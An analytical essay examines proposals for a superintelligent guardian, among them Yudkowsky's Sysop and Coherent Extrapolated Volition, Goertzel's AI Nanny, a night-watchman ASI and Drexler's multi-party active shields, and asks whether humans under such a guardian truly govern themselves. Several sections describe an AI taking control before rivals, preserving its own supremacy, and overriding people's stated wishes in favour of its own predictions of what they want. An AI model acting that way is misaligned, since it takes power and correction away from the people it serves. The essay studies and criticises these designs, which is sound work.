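# Human self-rule under a superintelligent guardian: proposed designs, historical precedents and the problem of control over the framework

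## The question and the terms it needs

Several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a superintelligent AI, if people ever build one they can trust, should do very little with its power. Depending on the proposal, it would prevent war, torture or the building of rival AIs, and people would keep running everything else. An early version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sysop, which would work somewhat like an operating system for the space humans live in. Later ones include a "night watchman" that keeps the peace between countries and an archipelago of self-governing communities. These proposals are attractive because humanity would keep its own politics while gaining a protector that no army or terrorist could defeat.

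A hypothetical town under such an arrangement elects a council and votes on taxes, schools, policing and bar closing times. A superintelligence watches over the whole world and enforces three rules: nobody may invade another country, mount a large-scale biological attack, or build a second superintelligence that could challenge the first. These rules are close to the central duties of the guardian that Neyman (2025) proposes in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), though his version, unlike the town's, has a procedure for amendment. The residents had no say in the three rules and cannot repeal them. In an ordinary year the rules never come up, because nobody in the town wants to invade a country or start a plague, and whatever the council votes for happens.

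The residents decide everything they actually want to decide, which suggests that the town governs itself. But they can do so because something far stronger lets them, and a vote to change any of the three rules would have no effect. Whether this counts as self-rule depends on what self-rule is, so we first need a few definitions.

### Superintelligence, singleton, guardian

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time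 conversation with "the scientific community". Wisdom and social skills matter for a guardian, which would have to judge whether troops near a border are on exercise or about to cross it.

The word "superintelligence" has recently acquired a second meaning. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. That definition includes spam filters. Writers on guardians use the word in Bostrom's much narrower sense, for something that remains hypothetical.

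Bostrom also supplied the term for the position such a machine might occupy. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

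That definition doesn't specify a political system. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no central body, such as a moral code that spreads until everyone finds it in their interest to obey. A singleton can contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could set its goals. If it is a superintelligent machine, people might hardly notice it in daily life, since it could act only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". Bostrom thinks it a mistake to assume that it would behave like a large human bureaucracy, micromanaging and adding to its own powers, though some singletons would.

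Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems of global coordination that rival powers may never solve among themselves, such as arms races or a scramble to colonise space that uses up its resources. He also warns that nothing outside a singleton could correct it if it went bad. When a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it or invade, its people may emigrate, and better ideas may filter in from its neighbours. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the hazard by deliberately keeping a variety of societies going inside it, which is close to the idea of the self-governing town.

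A guardian is a superintelligence that enforces a limited set of rules and leaves other decisions to people. Any guardian that can stop all its rivals has the first of Bostrom's two powers. It very likely has the second as well, in that it could levy taxes or redraw borders, but the proposals call for it not to do so.

In democratic theory, the political scientist Robert Dahl used "guardianship" for the claim that a class of superior knowers should govern, and he argued against it at length. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that a superintelligence might appear to have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human class could have. The case against guardians would then have to rest on something other than human ignorance. Unlike the guardians Dahl described, those in most of the proposals rule on only a few matters and claim no general right to govern.

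The framework is the guardian's rules together with its power to enforce, interpret or change them. The definition includes interpretation because even a short rule can be interpreted to cover many things. Suppose the town votes to fund a laboratory that grows dangerous viruses to make vaccines. If the guardian decides that this counts as preparing a biological attack and closes the laboratory, it has overruled the town without changing any of its three rules. A zone of self-rule is whatever the framework leaves to humans. It may be a territory, a community, or a set of decisions, such as taxes and schools, that people everywhere keep for themselves.

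### Being left alone and being free

On the view called freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin traced to Hobbes, Bentham and Mill, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. By this standard, the town is about as free as a town can be.

The standard example against defining freedom as non-interference is the kind master, which opens the discussion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*. The law allows him to treat his slaves as he pleases, but he is a decent man and never gives them an order. If freedom is non-interference, his slaves are free, or very nearly, and certainly freer than a brutal master's slaves. A slave would also become freer by getting better at staying on his master's good side. Most people find this hard to accept. The kind master's slaves are better off than the brutal master's, but it seems wrong to call them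 free, because their master could start giving orders tomorrow.

Republican political theory, which dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, builds its idea of freedom on that reaction. Its best-known living exponent is the philosopher Philip Pettit. His *Domination and Subordination* (2026) defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person suffers domination in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will, even if the agent never uses that power. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still dominated, because he acts by permission. Pettit told an interviewer in Prospect's *Just freedom* that you cannot be free under another person's will, "even if that other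 person is really nice to you". Freedom as non-domination is the absence of any such power over you. For Pettit, someone who finds out years later that another agent could have interfered all along was unfree during those years, so a guardian could still dominate people who didn't know it was there.

The same contrast applies to whole peoples. In a second example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an empire has unlimited authority over a colony but rarely uses it. The colony rebels, wins, and sets up its own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. Judged by interference, the colonists have lost freedom, but republicans say they have gained it. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769, writing about the lightly governed American colonies, that a power able to compel people to pay one penny can compel them to pay their last.

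Power over someone is not always domination, though. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can now refuse her a drink, but he does not dominate her, because he holds the keys on her terms and answers to her for them. Power that is properly controlled is not domination, but republicans disagree about what sort of control is enough. On Frank Lovett's procedural account, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. Pettit's democratic account requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. If three published rules really did bind the town's guardian, it might well pass Lovett's test, but it would fail Pettit's unless the people living under the rules had some control over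 them.

Some philosophers doubt that non-domination is a separate idea. They take the term to be an obscure name for secure non-interference, an objection William Paley seems to have raised in 1785. On this account, the kind master's slaves lack only the assurance that he will stay kind. If that is right, a guardian that was certain never to go beyond its rules would deprive the town of nothing except the three things it forbids. Pettit replies that a master with an exceptionally benevolent character also gives his slaves fairly good security, but they still have a master. The republican remedy is to reduce his power over them, which a better character does not do.

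Life would be miserable under even a fully lawful government if it regulated every detail, and many republicans accept that non-interference has some value in its own right. The town's wide latitude therefore counts in its favour on either view of freedom.

### The powerlessness objection

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard names, voice and exit, to the two usual remedies for people who dislike how an organisation treats them. Voice is influencing a system from inside it, by voting, protest, petition or argument, and exit is leaving one community or provider for another.

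The town's residents have both. They can vote the council out, and they can move to a town with better schools. The powerlessness objection is that neither remedy reaches the framework. Residents can argue and vote freely inside the zone, but no vote of theirs alters the three rules, and the same guardian enforces the same rules wherever they move. They govern themselves on terms that something else sets and could revise. On this argument, whoever controls the framework still rules them, just as much in the years when it does nothing. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has pressed a version of the argument against even a friendly superintelligence. Rost reaches a similar result from Pettit's definition, concluding that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates citizens who have no effective way to contest what it does.

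The objection is stronger than the complaint that a community cannot change its framework on its own. No town today can repeal its country's constitution, and few people think that this alone makes its residents unfree. In a democracy, they have a share in a larger body that can change the constitution. Pettit asks that citizens control the state together, in a way that protects each of them. He does not ask that each be able to veto it, which would be impossible because citizens disagree about what the state should do.

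Pettit describes three powers that would make a state dominating, and the checks on each. A state might force people to stay within its borders, which a constitutional right to leave would prevent. It might treat like cases differently, which the rule of law and independent courts hold in check. Or it might treat everyone alike but still impose whatever laws it pleased, which citizens can resist through elections and by contesting decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. The whole system passes Pettit's test if a resident who learns that the state will build a prison behind her house has good reason to think it was tough luck, and not the ill will of the authorities.

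The town's guardian could do well on some of this. Its rules don't stop anyone from moving, and it may be more even-handed than any human court. But it keeps the power to choose the rules, and the right to leave means less than it does among states. Pettit treats the fact that everyone must live under some state as a historical necessity for which no particular state is to blame. A worldwide guardian that prevents rivals is itself the reason people have nowhere else to go.

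### Four questions for every design

Proposals for guardians differ in a great many details, and so do the historical cases in which a strong power left a weaker people to manage its own affairs. Four questions bring out the differences that bear on the objection:

- What does the guardian decide?
- What remains for humans to decide?
- Who can change the line between the two?
- What holds the guardian to that line?

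In the town, the guardian decides about invasions, biological attacks and rival superintelligences, and the residents decide everything else. No human can change this division, and the guardian keeps to it only because of how its makers built it.

A design can give humans extensive self-rule but little control over how far it extends, or the reverse. One guardian might enforce forty prohibitions, any of which a world assembly could strike out by majority vote, while another enforces a single prohibition that no human could ever change. Someone who cares only about interference will prefer the single prohibition, but a republican of Pettit's kind will lean towards the forty.

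Saying that a guardian "would never do that" can mean two things. Pettit separates conditions that a constitution forces on officials from conditions that officials are morally required to meet and may meet of their own accord. Both can produce the same conduct for years. A guardian that follows its rules because humans could stop it if it broke them is like the constrained officials, while one that follows them purely from good character is like the kind master.

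Most of the proposals assume that the character is good, that is, that the AI does what its designers intended. Researchers call this property alignment. Neyman is explicit that his plan makes most sense in a world where people have "basically figured out" how to train AIs that they trust to be aligned. Whether anyone can do that is a separate and very large problem. If the AI is aligned, the guardian does not lie about its aims or use its position to take over, and it keeps to its three rules for as long as the town exists. Any problem that remains in the town must therefore exist even when everything works as planned.

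## Yudkowsky's Sysop: one operating system for human space

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, proposed one of the earliest guardians of this kind while working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one that benefits people and continues to do so however far it surpasses them. Most of the book-length document concerns the structure of the AI's goals. He discusses what the AI might then do with the world in an interlude of about seven pages.

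### The Transition Guide

Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to come from a "seed AI", a program that rewrites its own code and may improve very quickly. He called a Friendly superintelligence of this kind a Transition Guide. It would be smarter than any human, perhaps by a wide margin, and able to affect the world in ways that no person or group could. It would have to decide how much of the future to determine, and whether to acquire that much power at all.

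Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI should race to superintelligence and to the greatest material power it could get. People fear power because they live among humans, and humans tend to abuse it. In his view, evolution gave us that tendency because it benefited our ancestors, and an AI with a different origin need not have it. He made clear that his conclusion depended on this premise. If other kinds of mind can also go wrong when they gain power, the case for racing fails, and a Friendly AI would have to be able to notice that and hold back.

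### Two arguments for a single system

Yudkowsky developed the Sysop idea from a criticism of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. In the novel, most people have become software and live in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds or more, while some biological humans remain on Earth. Everyone is free, immortal and rich, and nobody goes to war. Yudkowsky objected that Egan never explains the peace, since a single aggressor is enough to start a war. Nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage at the limits of technology, so he considered both possibilities.

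Suppose an aggressor can overrun anyone without a superintelligence's protection, and each new superintelligence founds a polis so that people can choose which version of friendliness to live under. Most of the founders are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually one is an aggressor, and it consumes everyone in the Solar System not already protected by another superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades comes up.

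He gave no figures, but an example shows how the risk accumulates. Suppose each new superintelligence independently has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor. The chance that the first 100 are all safe is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one aggressor is about 63 per cent. After 500 it is above 99 per cent. Making each AI ten times safer only delays the problem, because the chance is then about 10 per cent after 100 AIs and 63 per cent after 1,000.

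The calculation assumes that each AI's chance of being hostile is independent of the others'. If developers all copy one design, their AIs will tend to be all safe or all hostile. In the extreme case, the chance of meeting an aggressor stays at 1 per cent, but all hundred AIs would be hostile if any were. The calculation also assumes that the good AIs stay inside their polises while newcomers arrive. They could instead inspect each newcomer and stop the dangerous ones, but then they would be doing jointly what Yudkowsky wanted one system to do.

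The argument for a Sysop also assumes that one aggressor is enough to cause catastrophe, which depends on how well defences work. In Yudkowsky's account, the people behind existing defences survive. A Sysop is as likely to turn out bad as any one polis. If that risk is 1 per cent, one Sysop is much safer than a hundred polises, but if the Sysop is bad, there is no independent polis to shelter in.

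If defence beats attack, no polis can be invaded. Yudkowsky thought this was worse, because a ruling class could set up a polis with no rule against coercion, create trillions of conscious minds inside it and torture them, and no outsider could stop them. He called this the "hell polis" problem. A right to leave would not help the victims, because their rulers made them and no one could enforce the right.

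Stopping hell polises requires a more powerful guardian than stopping aggressors, which only requires watching what communities do to one another. The guardian would have to see what happens inside every community, and inside every computer powerful enough to run a mind. The three rules of the town in the previous section, about invasion, biological attack and rival superintelligences, would not allow a guardian to intervene against torture inside a community.

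### Life under the Sysop

These arguments led Yudkowsky to think that the Transition Guide would probably turn itself into a Sysop, short for "system operator", the old name for the person who ran a shared computer or bulletin board. A computer's programs can use its memory or disk only through the operating system. The Sysop would control access to matter in the same way, first throughout the Solar System and later in all of human space.

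Citizens would control their own property through something like an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that an operating system accepts from programs. The interface could be invisible to anyone who disliked feeling interfered with. Such a person could do whatever they liked with the matter they owned, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this picture was childishly human. He used it to show that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

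Communities might run "Sysop skins", virtual operating systems with their own rules, on top of this layer. If a skin permitted people to create and abuse a conscious being, the underlying system would intervene. Brian Atkins, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute, told one sceptic that people could form governments or societies within the arrangement, or take no part in any. Yudkowsky doubted that the future would look like this collection of communities, because it did not seem strange enough to be real.

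He also sketched how the change might happen. The Transition Guide would develop nanotechnology by the quickest route, become or build a Sysop, and sweep the Earth with microscopic machines. Then it would offer everyone alive a choice between uploading (moving their mind onto a computer), with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on "Old Earth", if only for a while to think it over. Six billion was roughly the world's population in 2001. By mass, one share comes to about a third of Ceres, the largest asteroid, though nearly all of that mass would be in the Sun. Because the Sysop would already be in place when it made the offer, people could choose where to live under it but not whether it existed.

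Dividing the Solar System equally is difficult because software can copy itself. If the Sysop divided it again whenever a new mind appeared, people could clone themselves into poverty within seconds. Yudkowsky proposed dividing the mass once and tracking property from then on. Anyone creating a new citizen would have to give the newcomer at least a Minimum Living Space, perhaps enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe. He offered this only to show that the problem could be solved.

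Earth would be a refuge for those who preferred to stay human and keep twentieth-century technology. Yudkowsky called them "pedestrians", who are slow but still have rights. He thought it fair to leave them the planet if their share of humanity was at least Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Earth's share is about three millionths, so some 18,000 people would have been enough. The Sysop would remain unobtrusively present even there to stop anyone from building a hell polis, absorbing the other refugees, or making an AI on a home computer in order to torment it.

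### A prediction that the AI would settle

Yudkowsky held that the programmers of a Friendly AI do not get to decide whether it becomes a Sysop or ends up running a single polis. They give it moral starting points and the ability to correct them, and whether it becomes a Sysop then depends on the facts. If somebody proved that neither the aggressor nor the hell polis was a real danger, or that a Sysop would not help, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. He also treated the usual objections as factual claims, including the objection that no single entity can be trusted with power. If that is true, he thought, a Friendly AI will leave humanity in many independent civilisations.

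This protects everyone from the programmers' own politics, but it does not give the decision to the rest of humanity. If most people hated the idea of a Sysop, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to weigh their predicted frustration against that of people trapped in hell polises. The AI would treat their hatred as evidence about what is best, not as a vote.

Elsewhere in the same document, Yudkowsky wrote that what programmers tell a young AI is evidence about what Friendliness means. The AI later reaches what he called the Bayesian Boundary, where it understands people well enough to predict anything they would tell it, so their actual words add almost no information. It would still follow an instruction that the programmers would have given for good reasons, whether or not they gave it. Yudkowsky conceded that this would be annoying in a human, but argued that in an AI it is no sign of a failure to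 care.

The same reasoning would apply to a petition from the citizens. Human minds would still shape the framework, since the AI would base its conclusions on them. But the AI would already have predicted and weighed any protest against the framework, so voice in Hirschman's sense would have very little effect.

### The 2001 mailing-list dispute

Some months before the document appeared, Yudkowsky was defending the Sysop online to an unsympathetic audience, the Extropians. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes them as futurists centred in California who wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. On their mailing list, Gordon Worley complained in *Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001) that his own nanobots would build his computing matter, only for the Sysop to forbid some uses of it. He saw a choice between living free at the risk of destruction and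 living in a cage that was safe from nearly everything, and he chose the first. He granted that either would be better than the present, which he compared to a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

Yudkowsky answered with what he called his Standing Challenge, which was to name one concrete thing that you should be able to do and that a Sysop would prevent. Intangibles, such as having your nanobots fully under your own control, did not count. If nobody could name anything, he said, the Sysop took away no freedom. This is a good test for people who think of freedom as non-interference. But it excludes the republican objection, which is that somebody else holds the final control, however rarely they use it. A kind master's slaves would also have trouble naming something concrete that he prevents, yet republicans consider them unfree.

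One participant, Robert Bradbury, proposed manufacturing a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky replied that this was probably child abuse, but he wasn't sure. He thought it might be acceptable if some real woman had freely decided that she would not mind being copied, altered and erased to make someone happier. When another poster, Emlyn, objected that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid, Yudkowsky answered that what mattered was how far you expected it to decide such cases correctly.

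That reply concedes more than it seems to. Even on Lovett's account, the less demanding of the two republican accounts of domination, avoiding domination requires rules that everyone concerned knows. Citizens of Sysop space would know that nobody may harm another person without consent, but they would not know in advance how this principle applied to copied minds, edited memories or simulated people, and Yudkowsky didn't know either.

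Others asked whether they could leave. Justin Corwin wanted to run simulated people through an experiment that would hurt them, and to fly out of Sysop space if the Sysop refused. Yudkowsky asked Corwin how he would like to discover that he was himself a simulation with no rights. He added that the starship would have to be made of matter from the Solar System, all of which would be "SysopMatter". Anything Corwin built at another star would be SysopMatter too, although he would never notice unless he tried to torture someone. Yudkowsky thought unmodified biology could probably stay free of it. The hell polis argument requires an answer like this, because anyone who could leave the Sysop's reach could take victims along or make new ones outside.

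Jim Fehlinger worried that, to keep control, the Sysop would have to out-think any combination of its clients and so grow as they grew, possibly forever. He asked what would happen if it changed in some unforeseen way, and whether the clients could leave it behind or unanimously agree to get rid of it. Yudkowsky replied that a Sysop is a Friendly superintelligence that has concluded that this arrangement serves people best. If the arrangement broke down badly enough, the AI would stop being a Sysop, and people could leave in a lifeboat. He quoted Fehlinger's question about a unanimous vote but did not say whether one could remove the Sysop in ordinary times.

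In August 2001 the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg attacked the idea on practical grounds in *Sysops and enlightened despots*. He argued that enlightened despots rule badly because they need accurate information about what everyone wants, which no human ruler can have. An AI ruler would have to process about as much information as the rest of society put together. Either it would limit society's growth, or society would end up inside an ever larger system that spent most of its resources monitoring itself. Some threats might also be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could establish whether they were dangerous, so a guardian would have to forbid too much or let some dangers through. Because the guardian would have kept humanity from dispersing, a danger it missed might kill people who would otherwise have survived.

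Atkins had asked what stable future was possible besides a Sysop or death. In reply to Sandberg, Atkins compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what grows on top of it. The Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex being in its space. It could keep a record of each new thing it had examined, so it would use a steady amount of resources, as electricity or government does. It could find out what any smaller system would do by simulating it. Simulation does not answer the objection, because running a program shows what it has done so far but not what it will do later. A better defence is that the Sysop need not predict everything if it can block a harmful act when someone attempts it. That would work for a laser, but much less well for a slow harm that nobody recognises until it is under way.

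Sandberg also objected to presenting the Sysop as the only alternative to extinction, which he thought closed off the search for others. Atkins denied holding that view and asked to hear better proposals. He added that the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier and now spoke of the Transition Guide.

Yudkowsky (2001) publicly gave up the idea that December in *The Politics of Dancing*, writing "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He had not changed his mind about the two arguments, but he was tired of readers who pictured the Sysop as a tribal chief handing out favours. He blamed this on a human instinct to distrust any mind involved in a transaction. He added that people could have gone it alone under a Sysop, though he did not recommend it.

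In a message forwarded to the list the same day, Yudkowsky responded to the objection by arguing that the motives of a superintelligence that does not want to boss you around can protect you as well as a physical impossibility would. Worley had already proposed a "Unix" version, in which unconscious rules did the Sysop's job. Yudkowsky asked what difference it made, except to human psychology, whether a mind or a law of physics stopped people from hurting you.

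A republican would say that the difference between a guardian and gravity matters a great deal, because domination is a relation between agents and gravity isn't one. Whether a guardian has to be an agent is therefore a serious question for any design. Yudkowsky's other assurances are also hard to reconcile with the comparison to gravity. He had told Fehlinger that the AI would drop the whole arrangement if it stopped serving people well, whereas gravity stays the same whether or not it serves them. The assurance and the comparison are consistent only if the AI's underlying motive stays fixed while everything it does can change. Citizens could then rely on its goodwill, but not on any particular rule.

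### What survived in Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a new plan in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starting from the question that the Sysop plan had left to the AI. The first superintelligence would work out what humankind would want if people were better informed, could think faster, had spent longer maturing together, and "were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act where those wishes agreed. His simplest example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond that is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B.

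The plan was only a starting point, or "initial dynamic". Its main purpose was to find out what people would want in its place, which might be another AI, a legislature or a constitution. Yudkowsky compared the programmers' position with that of al-Qaeda members building a superintelligence. He would want those members to distrust their own moral code and consult everybody, so he had to do the same.

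Yudkowsky kept much of the Sysop's character as a guess about what humanity's extrapolated will would choose. He hoped it would choose background rules few enough for people to learn them all, and would leave the details of individual lives alone. These rules would work more like features of nature than like laws. He now described the arrangement as temporary, a "breathing space" in which humanity could grow up, and as emergency first aid that would not do humanity's work for it.

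Yudkowsky's Sysop of 2001 would have stopped any community that abused a mind it had created. In 2004 he gave up that guarantee by refusing to write a Bill of Rights into the initial dynamic, because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He accepted "a real possibility" that if only 20 per cent of people turned out to care about kindness, even after extrapolation, the other 80 per cent might adopt a rule letting anyone with computing power create innocent minds and torture them. That rule would legalise the hell polis, and preventing it had been one of his two reasons for wanting a Sysop.

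He also stopped treating individual consent as the foundation. He had once called himself a "protected memory" libertarian, after the way operating systems stop programs from touching one another's data, and had ruled out even the smallest contact without consent. By 2004 he was unsure. He argued that a collective process can decide to become an individualist one, but a process that consults each person separately can never revise the rules about how people affect one another. For example, an AI that followed each infant's own volition might help babies develop into something other than human adults, since a six-month-old has no wish to become one.

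Yudkowsky thought that the programmers should never steer the process while it ran, but that they could switch it off until the final decision to set it going. They might also appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

This goes further than the Sysop to meet the powerlessness objection. Each person's mind counts towards the framework, the programmers' minds count no more than anyone else's, and the result can replace the framework. But the AI consults its models of improved versions of living people. Yudkowsky saw the danger of this between humans. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's real will over his protests. He did not apply this rule to a superintelligence, because he did not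 think it would help Fred to have a genie that granted a disastrous wish after he dismissed its warnings. People would therefore lack this protection against a superintelligence, the ruler best able to claim to know their true wishes.

The AI would not explain itself either. Yudkowsky guessed that it would hurt people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they might start asking it for answers when they should be working out their own philosophy. He develops this worry about human agency in his later essays. But citizens cannot easily contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it.

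Yudkowsky expected that as people grew wiser, their actual decisions would eventually come to match their volitions, and direct voting would then determine what happened. This would give people a real power of amendment, but the AI would decide when it began, based on its own estimate of how well their decisions matched their volitions.

### Many watchers in place of one

A rival tradition rejects every version of the single system. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute in California, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann call a takeover by one AI a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario at best. They cite the philosopher Karl Popper's view that political thought advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and began asking whether there had to be a single ruler, and they argue that Yudkowsky has gone back to the first question. His approach also requires working out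 what humans really want before safety can be achieved, and philosophers have not settled that question in thousands of years.

They start from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies, states and machines that make requests of one another, with no overall goal. Most of these dealings are voluntary, and people usually enter a voluntary deal only if they expect to gain by it, so civilisation tends, imperfectly, to move in directions that benefit some people and harm nobody. They think more capable AIs should join this network as many separate participants that serve many different owners. They argue that designers who know how to make one AI act in humanity's interest should also be able to stop it from taking over, and that this is the better use of their skill. They take the US Constitution as a model because its framers concentrated on avoiding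 tyranny and set the parts of the government against one another.

Defence is the hard part, and they answer the deck of cards with a proposal by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for "active shields", automatic defences that detect attacks and respond to them. Many parties would run the shields, which would monitor one another and act immediately against any that malfunctioned. The monitoring would reveal information to people only if it met criteria that everyone had agreed in advance. As a precedent they cite ThinThread, a surveillance system at the US National Security Agency that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001.

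Such a system would still, in their words, hold "an effective monopoly of force", and, as under the Sysop, a town could not repeal the ban on aggression. It differs from the Sysop in who controls the framework. People would agree on the criteria, and no single mind could reinterpret them, since the other watchers would treat the attempt as a fault. The plan is weaker against the hell polis, because shields that look for weapons would not detect a community torturing minds on its own computers unless the parties had agreed to look for that too.

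The shields would also be difficult to put in place. They would need computers that nobody can break into, and when the paper came out hardly anyone was paying to build them. All sides would have to deploy together, because whichever finished first could strike before the others were ready, and fear of this could push even peaceful governments into striking first. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer" to this problem. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids a race among watchers by having a single AI take control before any rival can.

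Their historical evidence is weaker than they suggest. They argue that civilisation has already been tested against superintelligences because it has lived with large corporations and states. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes corporations and states, and the US Constitution has only ever restrained officials who were about as intelligent as the people watching them.

Peterson and colleagues concede a further weakness. Civilisation serves people who have something to trade, and once machines outdo humans at every skill, most people will have nothing to sell. They propose Drexler's "Inheritance Day", on which every living person would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. It would happen only once, so that nobody could gain a larger share by having more descendants. Yudkowsky dealt with self-copying minds in the same way. The shares would be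 released gradually, because most people have no experience of managing capital. Under this plan, people would keep their influence over the machines through ownership, and someone who sold or lost their whole share would have very little left to bargain with.

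## The night-watchman superintelligence and whether a narrow mandate stays narrow

A guardian that only had to keep the peace could have a much smaller mandate than Yudkowsky's Sysop. The most detailed plan for one is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, published in July 2025 by Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment. The term "night-watchman" comes from political philosophy, and at least two earlier writers had proposed something similar. Under any of these proposals, the guardian may not keep to the small mandate it starts with.

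### The minimal state and the AI Nanny

A night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, and does very little else. The German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle coined the term in the nineteenth century as an insult. The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended such a state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neyman summarizes its two duties as protecting people's rights and preserving its own monopoly on violence, for example by dismantling militias that would interfere.

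Nozick imagined people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate a territory, and it forbids people who have not joined to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Nozick thought the agency should then compensate them, which it could do by protecting them too. An agency that began by defending paying customers ends up governing everyone in the territory. Nozick told this story to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anybody's rights, but it also shows why an organisation whose only job is protection might extend its power over people who never hired it.

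The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a guardian with a wider job and a time limit. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011; journal version 2012) argued that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, that nobody can stop its advance, and that a reliably friendly superintelligence is far beyond present science. He thought a more limited AI should be easier to build. It would keep the planet under control while people worked out what to build next, then step aside, as a nanny does when the children grow up.

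The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance, a huge force of robots, and connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. It would be programmed with strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would prevent any technology that threatened its work, and it would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food and housing. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it had misunderstood its instructions. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary, it would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

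The majority test gives ordinary people more influence than Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition does, because it depends on what people as they are would oppose. But the Nanny itself predicts what they would oppose, and they cannot remove it. One objector asked Goertzel what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake. He answered only "Oops." He himself called the idea odious, in the way that government is odious, and asked critics for a less odious realistic alternative.

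The time limit also concedes less than it seems to, because control would pass to another AI and not back to humans. If people still did not know how to build a good successor after 200 years, Goertzel thought one obvious possibility was to launch the Nanny again.

### Guarding only boundaries

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as "davidad", came much closer to Neyman's version. In August 2022 he described on Twitter a "night watchman Singleton" that would guarantee its citizens, human or AI, a baseline level of security and do nothing more. Everyone could then have their own AI, since the watchman would stop the AIs from going to war. He admitted that if the watchman failed, everything would be lost.

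Dalrymple thought that a guardian might be able to provide this security by protecting boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) includes the AI researcher Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a computer network's firewall and a national border. The formal version borrows the Markov blanket from statistics, which is a layer of variables between an inside and an outside. Anyone who knows the state of the layer learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Boundaries are attractive for this purpose because a guardian could tell that a bullet had crossed somebody's skin without knowing what makes a life go well.

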